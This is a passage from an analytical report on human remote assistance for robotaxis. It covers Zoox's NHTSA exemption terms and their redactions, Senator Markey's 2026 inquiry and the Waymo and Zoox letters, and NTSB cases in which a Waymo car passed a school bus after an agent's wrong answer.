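The plan for emergency services also describes powers that have little to do with driving. A remote operator can open the doors, unlock the panel covering the vehicle's documents, and check the state of the battery. Police and firefighters can speak to the operator by phone or through an audio system in the doors.

Only a remote operator or Zoox's on-site team can switch off autonomous mode. The rescuers at the Cruise crash had wanted that car's autonomous mode switched off, and rescuers who read Zoox's plan will at least know whom to ask. They can also check that it is off by looking at the indicator lights at each end of the robotaxi, which are green in autonomous mode and orange, purple or unlit otherwise.

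The operator can play recorded messages to people outside the vehicle. One warns that the vehicle is about to move, and another says that it will not move and that people can approach. According to the plan, an operator "with situational awareness" will trigger every message. A firefighter who approaches after hearing the second message relies on the operator to be right, and a mistake could injure someone as easily as a wrong answer to the ADS could.

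### What NHTSA kept from the public

NHTSA redacted several parts of the letter after Zoox asked it to treat them as confidential business information:

- Part of the description of the remote assistants' work. The gap comes after a sentence about their availability and before one about audio contact with the supervision centre.
- The end of condition 6, on remote driving.
- The whole of condition 8.
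- The type of metrics that Zoox had to supply for August 2025 before it could run more than 50 robotaxis at once.
- The software version in condition 15.
- All the appendices, which include the list of vehicles and the operating areas.

According to a note at the end, the redacted terms include "the specific operational parameters for remote operations". Outsiders would need these details to judge Zoox's claims about its tacticians. Condition 8 may set a staffing ratio or a minimum connection quality, but this is a guess based on its position straight after the rule on attentive assistants. NHTSA may also have limited the speed and the connection delay, as Zoox's patent application does, but the numbers for any such limits are not public.

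The secrecy also leaves it unclear whether Zoox's robotaxis had to be able to refuse a tactician's guidance. Nothing in the published text requires a robotaxi to check that guidance or allows it to reject it. But condition 14 forbids Zoox to operate in any way inconsistent with its exemption application unless NHTSA agrees first. Under the published terms, Zoox would therefore have needed NHTSA's agreement to drop checks like those in the patent application if its exemption application describes them, but not otherwise.

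Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep information confidential. A competitor could learn from Zoox's software settings, and an attacker might benefit from knowing the limits of the remote connection. Neither reason is very persuasive for withholding a figure such as the number of robotaxis per assistant, which Cruise gave to a television network in 2023.

### The monthly reports

Condition 20 required Zoox to send NHTSA a monthly list of events, including every "unplanned input" from a person inside or outside the robotaxi that helped a trip continue or dealt with a situation the ADS could not manage. Under a footnote, this includes confirmation, assistance and guidance by a remote assistant "for any reason", so Zoox had to report brief confirmations as well as paths around roadworks.

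Zoox also had to list system failures, unplanned disengagements of the ADS, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, very hard braking or acceleration, and any loss of connection with the operations centre lasting more than 15 seconds. At 45 mph, a robotaxi covers almost 1,000 feet in 15 seconds, so it could drive that far while unable to receive a stop order, and Zoox would not have to list the lost connection.

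For each event, the report had to give the start and end times, the location, the weather, the robotaxi's speed just beforehand and the software version. It also had to describe what started the event and any part remote assistance played. Condition 21 required Zoox to report each vehicle's mileage.

With that information, NHTSA could calculate how often people helped per mile and what share of driving time that help took up. Cruise and the New York Times used these two measures in 2023. The locations would show whether the same junction caused trouble every week, and the speeds would show whether assistants helped moving robotaxis or only stationary ones.

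The list could become very long. If 50 robotaxis each drove 1,500 miles in a month, they would cover 75,000 miles. One input every 50 miles would produce 1,500 entries, and one every five miles would produce 15,000. NHTSA would need software or a long manual review to find a pattern in that many entries.

The reports would also omit some of the help tacticians give. An input counts as unplanned only if Zoox did not plan its time or place before the trip. If the company had decided in advance that a tactician would approve every left turn at a particular junction, it could argue that those approvals need not be listed. A tactician also gives no input when they only watch a ride, or when the robotaxi stops needing help before they reply. Cruise included such withdrawn requests in its count of sessions, so its figures and Zoox's would not be directly comparable.

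More importantly, the condition did not require Zoox to record whether an answer was right or whether the robotaxi accepted it. NHTSA could investigate further, because condition 22 required Zoox to keep video of each event for at least four months. The video had to include forward and rear views from the robotaxi, so an official could compare a tactician's answer with the road ahead. But Zoox did not have to keep the view shown on the tactician's screen, which may have been delayed or less clear.

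Condition 18 set shorter deadlines for anything that put people at risk. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or injury, and five business days to report a robotaxi that had stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. The notice had to state whether the ADS was engaged. A company can state this correctly without mentioning a remote assistant's mistake, as Waymo did in its red-light report. The monthly report should have supplied the missing detail for any Zoox crash that followed a tactician's input.

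Zoox could also run at most 50 robotaxis at a time until it had submitted its first monthly report with a full month of data, met NHTSA and "reasonably" considered the agency's feedback. The published text does not set a standard the data must meet, such as a maximum number of inputs per mile. It also does not require Zoox or NHTSA to publish the reports. The agency could therefore have had better evidence about Zoox's remote assistance than the public has had about any robotaxi company.

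### The exemption that replaced it

The demonstration exemption was due to expire on 4 August 2026 and did not allow Zoox to charge fares. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the first one. NHTSA invited public comments on the application in March 2026, in the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*.

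In its reply, the Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, a group of transport unions, urged NHTSA to reject the application and write general rules for automated vehicles instead (TTD, 2026). It also wanted the agency to require data on remote human interventions, malfunctions, lost connections and robotaxis that cluster together. Zoox already had to report much of this under the demonstration exemption, but a new exemption would have its own terms.

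NHTSA granted the application in late July 2026. The new exemption took effect on 31 July, four days before the old one expired, and runs until 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight federal standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and lights, and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). It can therefore change Zoox's permissions without deciding the whole case again. NHTSA suggested in its March notice that it would publish letters changing the operating terms, which would be an improvement on the redacted conditions of 2025.

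Reuters reported only one term about remote staff, that all of them must work in the United States. This probably changed little at Zoox, since Senator Markey's office had found that Waymo was the only major operator with remote assistants overseas. Zoox must also publish maps of its operating areas and report crashes and inappropriate stops. Reuters did not report whether NHTSA kept the duty of constant attention, the limits on remote driving or the monthly list of unplanned inputs.

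To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the robotaxi was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reported that NHTSA acknowledged in its decision that no federal performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver. NHTSA could compare the robotaxi's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for the ADS or the people who advise it.

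NHTSA hopes to develop the first such standards within three years, with help from SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. This SAE affiliate runs the AVSC, so the industry's view that remote assistance is not safety-critical may well come up again in that work.

Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026 and published its safety case at about the same time, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox still needed permits from the California DMV and the CPUC to charge passengers in its home state.

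Zoox reportedly watched every ride in 2024, but the larger fleet will make that harder. If Zoox ran at the same time all 5,000 vehicles that the exemption allows, it would need 5,000 assistants on duty to assign one to each. At the ratio Cruise gave in 2023, one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, it would need about 250 to 330. Each assistant would have to notice trouble in any of 15 or more robotaxis, including those that had not asked for help.

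## February and March 2026: Senate testimony and the companies' letters

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, about their remote assistance staff. He asked how many cars each assistant covered, whether staff could change a car's path or drive it, how often they helped, where they worked, how long messages took to arrive, and whether their advice had contributed to any crash.

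Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration, but complained that "directly operating a vehicle" can be hard to distinguish from "issuing specific directives" to its software. The same distinction is hard to draw in J3016's roadworks example.

Markey also cited an old discrepancy. In 2021, an anonymous former Waymo operator told Reuters that he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day, yet Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The operator may have used the word loosely, since answering a car's request for help does not switch off its ADS. But Waymo had not published a count of answered requests, which could have clarified what he meant.

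### The hearing of 4 February

The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on self-driving cars, *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). His *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) covered Waymo's safety record, its Chinese competitors and the jobs it creates, but did not mention remote assistance.

The subject first came up indirectly, when Senator Andy Kim asked about cyberattacks. Peña replied that Waymo protects a car's safety-critical systems from external connections, so nobody can "connect to it and drive it remotely" (transcript of the broadcast *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, 2026). He was talking about hackers, so his answer did not establish what Waymo's own staff could do.

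Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026) quotes Markey's exchange with Peña about the staff. "They provide guidance," Peña said. "They do not remotely drive the vehicles." He said the car asks for guidance in certain situations but is "always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks", and that the person's reply is "just one additional input". When Markey asked whether a person helps the car through difficult driving scenarios, Peña said yes.

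Peña then disclosed that some of these people worked in the Philippines. He could not tell Markey how many, or what share of the total. Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable".

### The claim that people drove the cars from the Philippines

The testimony spread quickly, and some accounts changed its meaning. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reproduced a social media post claiming that Waymo's safety chief had said the company "employs remote vehicle operators in the Philippines". On 16 February, Republican congressman Buddy Carter asked the Department of Transportation to investigate. Carter (2026) also attributed the phrase "remote vehicle operators" to Peña and warned that people abroad might have "directly controlled" the behaviour of cars on American streets.

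Peña's testimony supports the claim that people in the Philippines advise Waymo's cars, but he denied that they drive them, and no evidence has emerged that anyone drove one from there. The denial comes from Waymo but has some outside support. According to the company's later letter to Markey, TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit also assessed whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

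Markey objected to people overseas "influencing American vehicles", so correcting the claim does not answer him. A person can influence a car a great deal without driving it, as the wrong guidance in Chandler showed.

Waymo's replies to the press also left out some of what its staff do. A spokesperson told the news site Decrypt, in remarks that Blaze Media quoted, that the agents "answer, generally speaking, multiple-choice questions". That may describe most requests, but Waymo had explained in 2024 that agents could also propose a path. The spokesperson reportedly added that agents in both countries were licensed and trained for the regions they support. Waymo specified in its letter that agents in the Philippines must hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, and are trained in the road rules of the places they support.

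### Koopman on being "in charge"

The day after the hearing, Koopman examined Peña's answer phrase by phrase in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argued that being "in charge of" the driving task is different from performing all of it. A head chef, for example, is in charge of a dinner that other people partly cook. Peña's wording is therefore consistent with Koopman's earlier argument that agents do some of the driving.

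He was equally unimpressed by the phrase "one additional input". He argued that a person pressing an accelerator pedal is still a driver, even though the pedal is also just one of the inputs a modern car's computer uses to set how much power goes to the wheels.

Koopman is right that neither phrase rules out a person doing part of the driving. The number of inputs is also a poor measure of their influence, since one answer can determine whether a car enters a junction. But the pedal is an imperfect comparison, because a driver presses it continuously and watches what happens, while a Waymo agent may answer one question and move on to another car.

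He goes further and suggests that a Waymo car could be said to drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human driver supervises it and must be ready to take over. This is the weakest part of his argument, because an agent answering a question has no brake pedal and is not watching the road for other dangers. If the car were at Level 2 during those seconds, nobody would be supervising it.

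Koopman also invited readers to show him any written statement by Waymo that its remote assistants are not drivers. Waymo came close to saying this on 17 February, when it wrote to Markey that "we do not utilize remote drivers" and that its ADS is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". But "responsible for" has the same weakness as "in charge of", because a person can be responsible for work that somebody else partly does.

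### Waymo's letter and blog post of 17 February

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, signed the letter to Markey. The same day, Waymo published a short blog post that made many of the same points.

McNamara describes a pool of agents. When a car sends a request, the system matches it with a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent replies and returns to the pool. No agent continuously follows a particular car or group of cars. McNamara therefore rejects Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who he says actively monitor a flight throughout.

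According to McNamara, agents give advice only when the ADS requests it. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The ADS may also request advice even when it "can confidently proceed", which he calls a helpful safety redundancy. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic lights seem to have been requests of this kind.

"Only when requested" may be accurate for these agents, but it does not cover everything Waymo's staff can do. During the power cut, for example, they ordered the whole fleet to pull over. McNamara does not mention such orders, so a senator would get an incomplete account of what staff can make the cars do.

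The letter describes a car's ability to refuse suggestions more firmly than the 2024 post did. McNamara writes that the ADS can reject suggestions, that Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe paths, and that the company validates this in every software release. His example is the 2024 video in which a car delays following a suggested path because of a cyclist. Once the road clears, the car backs up to create space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

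In that example, the car chooses when to follow the assistant's suggestion but eventually follows it. McNamara does not give an example of a car rejecting a wrong answer about a traffic signal or explain what the car would check such an answer against.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

Waymo says about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through outside vendors.

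These figures give about 43 cars per agent, compared with the 15 to 20 driverless cars per assistant that Cruise claimed in 2023. The real ratio varies because some cars are parked or charging and some agents may be busy with a crash. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* described the 70 agents as "overseeing" the 3,000 robotaxis, but Waymo says the agents do not watch cars that have not sent a request.

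The 70 agents include the US-based Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior assistants. They deal with collisions and emergency services, talk to passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. General agents handle the other requests. McNamara assures Markey that agents in the Philippines do not handle the "most complex emergent tasks".

He does not say whether general agents or the Event Response Team suggest paths. In 2024, Waymo said it reserved path suggestions for the most complex situations. The Event Response Team might handle these, but all the letter's examples of the team's work concern crashes and other emergencies. A general agent in the Philippines may therefore be able to draw a path for a car in Phoenix, which Waymo has not ruled out.

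Waymo's figures also give an upper limit on how much human help its cars could have received. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most 10.6 seconds on each mile. If the cars average 12 mph, that is at most 3.5% of their driving time, near the top of the 2–4% Cruise gave for its sessions. The true share must be lower, because agents spend part of each shift waiting and some of their tasks are unrelated to driving.

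### The tool that moves a car at 2 mph

Markey had asked whether Waymo ever allows remote staff to drive a car. McNamara replied that the company "has not used remote driving", then described a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward. The car travels a short distance at 2 mph, at "fixed steering angles", until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

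Its purpose is clear, since a lorry could hit a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. The car might need to drive about 15 metres to reach the shoulder, which would take 17 seconds at 2 mph. If it kept the same steering angle throughout, it would end up pointing away from the road. The plural "angles" may mean that the car turns towards the shoulder at one angle and straightens up at another.

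McNamara cites J3016's definitions of remote assistance and remote driving in a footnote, so they are a reasonable test of the tool. As with any movement at crawling speed, which definition it meets depends on whether the agent or the ADS steers, watches for obstacles and brakes.

The word "prompt" suggests assistance, but the fixed steering angles suggest remote driving, because an ADS following its own path would normally adjust the steering as it went. An ADS that could plan its own way onto the shoulder would also have little need for the tool. McNamara does not explain who selects the angles or whether the car still brakes for obstacles. He says the ADS can reject path suggestions, but he does not say it can reject this prompt.

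As described, the tool looks more like tightly restricted remote driving than advice. Waymo could change that assessment by confirming that the ADS chooses the steering angles and does the braking.

The classification affects whether the letter is accurate. If nobody has used the tool outside training, Waymo "has not used" remote driving on the road, whatever the tool is called. But McNamara also denies that there are people "who are able to start driving an AV remotely", which would be false if using the tool counts as remote driving. Waymo did not mention the tool in its blog post *Advice, not control*.

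Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported Waymo as saying that remote staff had never moved its robotaxis on US roads. This is true of the 2 mph tool, by Waymo's account, but it is too broad as a description of the agents' work, because they suggest paths and cars often move as a result.

### Zoox's letter of 3 March

Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, replied to Markey in a three-page letter that does not address the questions one by one. He describes mostly the same arrangement as Waymo does. The ADS requests help, and a tactician assesses the scene or suggests a path. The ADS then determines whether and how to carry out the guidance. The tactician's screen includes the robotaxi's planned next action, so the tactician can compare the plan with the scene.

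Unlike Waymo, Zoox has its tacticians monitor the fleet, but Nalevanko writes that they are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. This appears to conflict with the duty of constant attention in the federal exemption Zoox was then operating under.

The two statements are compatible if "in the loop" refers only to helping the ADS with a decision. But a tactician who must watch the robotaxis and can stop them does not need a request to affect a trip. Nalevanko cites the exemption as express permission to use TeleGuidance but does not mention the duty to be ready to stop each robotaxi. Someone who read only his letter would think the tacticians had less power than NHTSA required.

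Nalevanko also writes that even if a tactician's view is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This is the strongest claim in either company's letter about a vehicle not following guidance.

This is plausible for outdated information about physical objects, such as a gap that a cyclist has since entered, but much less so for an answer the robotaxi cannot check, such as what a police officer's hand signal means. Markey's office later doubted all seven companies' assurances of this kind, citing a Waymo car that passed a school bus.

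Zoox has a more convincing answer to the kind of overload Waymo experienced in December. It monitors how busy its tacticians are across its centres and can bring in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option is particularly useful because it also reduces the number of requests. But Nalevanko does not specify how heavy the workload must be before Zoox acts, or how quickly it would take robotaxis off the road.

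In its letter of 26 March, Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take control when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At the February hearing, Tesla executive Lars Moravy had told Senator Kim, in an answer about hacking, that nobody outside the car could access its driving, stopping and steering controls.

### How much the delay matters

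Markey was concerned that an assistant, particularly one overseas, might give advice based on an outdated view of the road. He cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds worsened driving performance. But a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously, so the result does not apply directly to an assistant who answers a question.

Waymo gave a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Zoox later told the senator's staff that its worst case was 333 milliseconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). At 25 mph, a car travels 11.2 metres a second, which gives these distances:

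| Delay | Distance travelled at 25 mph |
|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds (Waymo's US median) | 1.7 metres |
| 250 milliseconds (Waymo's overseas median) | 2.8 metres |
| 333 milliseconds (Zoox's worst case) | 3.7 metres |
| 1 second spent deciding | 11 metres |
| 5 seconds spent deciding | 56 metres |

An exchange includes at least two of these one-way delays, because the picture has to reach the agent and the reply has to return. If an agent takes five seconds to decide, a car that keeps moving at 25 mph covers about 59 metres before a reply arrives from a US centre and about 61 metres before one arrives from the Philippines. The agent's decision time affects this distance far more than the agent's location does. McNamara says that the average exchange, including the agent's decision, takes "a matter of seconds".

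He is less convincing when he plays down physical distance. He notes that Waymo's US centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart, but Manila is roughly 11,200 kilometres from San Francisco. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so that distance adds at least 56 milliseconds each way for a car in San Francisco, more than half the gap between Waymo's two median delays.

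Markey had asked for the worst-case delay as well as the average. Waymo did not provide the worst case, and a median does not show it. McNamara says that agents must report a serious delay to a supervisor or specialist, and that a car without a stable connection will look for a safe place to pull over.

If the car is stopped, the main risk is that the scene changes before the reply arrives. A cyclist at 12 mph covers 27 metres in five seconds, so a gap that was empty when the agent looked may be occupied by the time the car moves. Both companies say the car checks guidance against current conditions before acting on it. If the checks work, they protect against this error whether the network or the agent causes the delay.

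Waymo does not require its cars to wait for staff after a possible collision. Its collision alerts are designed to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm the crash, but the ADS will pull over "with or without this confirmation". The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 did not wait for staff either. Waymo's software may check for a trapped person before it moves the car, but McNamara does not describe such a check.

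### What Waymo changed and what both companies withheld

Waymo's central claim was the same in February 2026 as in May 2024: the agent contributes information, and the ADS drives. The description around it had changed:

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the service | Fleet response | Remote Assistance |
| What the car does with advice | Considers it alongside other information | Decides whether to "use or reject" it |
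| Staff on duty | No figure | About 70 |
| Locations | Not given | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Moving a stranded car | Not mentioned | A 2 mph tool, unused outside training |

Waymo changed the name gradually. It was already using "remote assistance" when it announced the TÜV SÜD audit in 2025, but it still referred to "fleet response teams" in a statement to Carscoops after the hearing. More importantly, Waymo stressed in 2026 that the car can reject help, whereas in 2024 it had mostly explained how the car gets it.

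Neither company disclosed how often its cars receive help. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Nalevanko did not address the question. According to Markey's office, none of the seven companies would provide the figure.

McNamara confirmed that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, but defended keeping the numbers secret. He argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well the ADS performs, because the vast majority are resolved before an agent answers. He also said the data is a trade secret and would reveal Waymo's engineering progress and expansion plans to competitors.

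His first reason has some merit, because a count that includes cleanliness checks and withdrawn requests would make the cars seem more dependent on people than they are. But Markey had also asked how often human input changed the driving plan, which would exclude both. McNamara did not provide that figure either, although he claimed that requests per mile had fallen "materially".

Outsiders cannot use the staffing figures to work out how often a car receives help. With 70 agents and 4 million miles a week, a car would receive help about every 3 miles if agents spent half their shifts on exchanges lasting 15 seconds each, but about every 28 miles if they spent a tenth of their shifts on exchanges lasting 30 seconds each.

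Waymo also withheld its internal rules, including the number of cars per agent and the limits on what staff may do. McNamara warned that publishing these details, or the incident records that Markey had requested, could create a national security risk and help competitors. He said the company was unwilling to put them in a letter that might become public without legal protection. This objection is reasonable for instructions that an attacker could exploit, but weak for the ratio of agents to cars, since Waymo had published both its fleet size and the number of agents on duty.

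The refusal to discuss crashes and near misses involving remote assistance is harder to justify. Waymo had already admitted to the press in 2021 that its staff gave the van in Chandler wrong guidance, so at least that incident was public. Motional, a smaller operator, answered the question in one sentence of its letter, saying it had had no such crash or near miss.

Zoox referred Markey to its public crash reports, which Nalevanko said would indicate whether TeleGuidance had played any role in a reportable event. That commitment is useful, but it does not cover a wrong answer that caused no reportable event. Waymo said it does not redact the narratives in its crash reports or seek confidential treatment for them. This is a weaker commitment, because an unredacted narrative can still omit the remote assistant.

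Waymo probably has much of the evidence needed to assess its agents' mistakes. According to McNamara, the company logs every exchange and grades agents on correctness as well as speed. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo has to identify wrong answers to enforce that rule, and its logs should show whether the car followed each one. It has not published the number of wrong answers or the share that its cars rejected.

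## Since March 2026: A wrong answer about a school bus, and the response

Before March 2026, the public learned about mistakes by Waymo's agents only from Waymo or the press. On 3 March, the NTSB, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published a question that one car had sent to an agent and the agent's wrong answer.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report based partly on video. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction, so oncoming drivers had to stop too.

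An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo car's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. A total of six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

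The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The agent had to judge both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and could have been wrong about either. A still picture might have caught the lights between flashes, though the stop arms should have been visible. The agent may also have seen other cars passing and assumed the signals were off. No public evidence favours any of these explanations, and the report does not give the time between the question and the reply.

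### Which promise of rejection failed

Waymo had told Senator Markey that its ADS can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. The Austin case hardly tests the claim about paths, because the agent did not suggest a path. The car was already in an open lane across the street from the bus, so a collision check would have given it no reason to stop unless a child was crossing or about to cross.

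The case does test the broader claim that the ADS can reject what an agent tells it. The car had stopped, and its software had enough evidence of an active school bus to send the question. The stop arms were still out when the car moved after the reply. Either the software gave the agent's answer more weight than its own evidence, or it had not recognised the stop arms with much confidence. Either way, the ability to reject advice did not prevent an illegal manoeuvre.

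Waymo's wording is still true in a narrow sense, since a car that can reject advice need not always do so. But it is much less reassuring if the car accepts a false answer when the law requires it to wait.

A safer design could have the car accept a "Yes" immediately but ask a second agent to confirm a "No". After a wrong "Yes", the car waits behind an ordinary stationary bus for a minute or so, but after a wrong "No" it may drive past children crossing the road. If each agent were wrong once in a thousand answers and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, because a poor camera view could mislead both agents.

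The NTSB reports that the car moved after the agent replied, but it has not determined that the reply caused the movement. Koopman (2026) goes further, calling the case a "Remote Assistant Triggered Incident" in his conference slides. His reading is the natural one, because the car stopped, sent a question and set off after the answer. A software defect could still have contributed, and Waymo had recently reported one whose visible effects were much the same.

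### The other school buses

In December 2025, Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, in certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo reported that all the affected cars had already received corrected software.

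The violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The NTSB has published a remote exchange for only one of these cases, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved an agent, and it would be wrong to blame remote staff for all of them. A software update cannot be assumed to have fixed the whole problem either, because better recognition of buses would not prevent a violation caused by an agent's wrong answer unless the car also stopped relying on that answer.

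Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company could already keep its cars away, since it had recalled its whole San Francisco fleet during the December power cut. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests less drastic measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

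On 23 January, the day the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's Mauricio Peña said the company's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. He said none of the events in question had involved a collision, and he was confident Waymo performed better around school buses than human drivers. He pointed out that the district had been recording more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers.

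Human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so that total alone is not a fair comparison. Koopman offers only a rough estimate that Waymo's rate of violations was perhaps ten times as high as that of human drivers. A proper comparison would need the number of encounters for each group. In the statement CBS News carried, Peña did not discuss what remote agents had contributed.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB later added another case to its investigation, in which a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding. In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the January case still gave no probable cause. CBS News expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, and Koopman expected 12 to 24, which puts the final report between early 2027 and early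 2028. He also warns that companies and regulators need not follow the NTSB's recommendations, and that NHTSA has often failed to respond to them satisfactorily.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the incidents, so it could examine the agents' answers as well as the software.

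Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are running. A citation also depends on somebody recording the violation, so a car that passes a bus without an enforcement camera may never receive one. Koopman thinks most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry these cameras.

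### After the collision in Santa Monica

On the day the NTSB opened the school bus investigation, another Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes what an agent did afterwards.

The car was empty and travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street, walked around the front of it and ran into the road from behind a large Chevrolet. The Waymo car braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes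 as peer-reviewed.

A remote assistant could not have prevented the collision. Even if one had been watching and reacted in two seconds, the car would have travelled more than 17 metres before a stop order reached it.

The agent, who was also in Novi, called 911 and later "provided the vehicle with directions" to move to the kerb north of the crash site. The car stayed there until the police arrived. In the Cruise crash of 2023, the car tried to pull over after a twentieth of a second, with the pedestrian underneath it. The outcome in Santa Monica was much better, and a person helped decide where the car should go next.

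The NTSB calls this remote assistance and cites J3016's definition. It does not specify whether the agent drew a path, chose a place to stop or answered a request from the car. If the agent began the exchange, it would be an exception to Waymo's statement to Senator Markey that agents give advice only when the ADS requests it. Either way, somebody had to judge whether a two-tonne car could safely move after hitting a child who was still nearby. A wrong judgment could have injured the child further, even though the agent had no pedals and the car was hardly moving.

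NHTSA's investigation of the crash covers both how the car should behave near schools and what Waymo did after the impact, so it may reveal more about the agent's role.

### The ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday in March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a bystander's video that lasts nearly two minutes. The car had come to pick up a passenger and had stopped sideways across the road while trying to make a U-turn.

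A police officer appeared about 30 seconds into the video and used his phone to scan a code on the side of the car, which connected him to Waymo's specialists. He was inside the car about half a minute later. With the specialists' help, he took almost another minute to switch off the ADS and drive into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance had taken another route by then, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

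Waymo's staff helped the officer take over, but none drove the car away, which is consistent with the company's claim that it does not use remote driving. Waymo's 2 mph tool would not have applied, because it is meant for high-speed roads. Axios does not report whether an agent first tried to suggest a path, or whether the car rejected one.

The case suggests that less remote control is not always safer. A remote driver might have cleared the road before the officer arrived, if one was free and had a good view of the people around the car. But Waymo would have had to let staff drive its cars remotely, which brings risks of delay and hacking. An officer standing beside the car could move it without a video link or any new powers, but needed a driver's seat, which Zoox's robotaxis do not have.

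Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the obstruction "an unacceptable operational failure" and argued that a company should withdraw a system that cannot handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis. Koopman told Axios that people are good at muddling through unfamiliar situations, where machine learning is weakest. His comment applies more to the officer than to the remote staff, who can use their judgment only through the controls Waymo gives them.

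### Senator Markey's findings

On 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its report on the seven companies' letters. It had five main findings:

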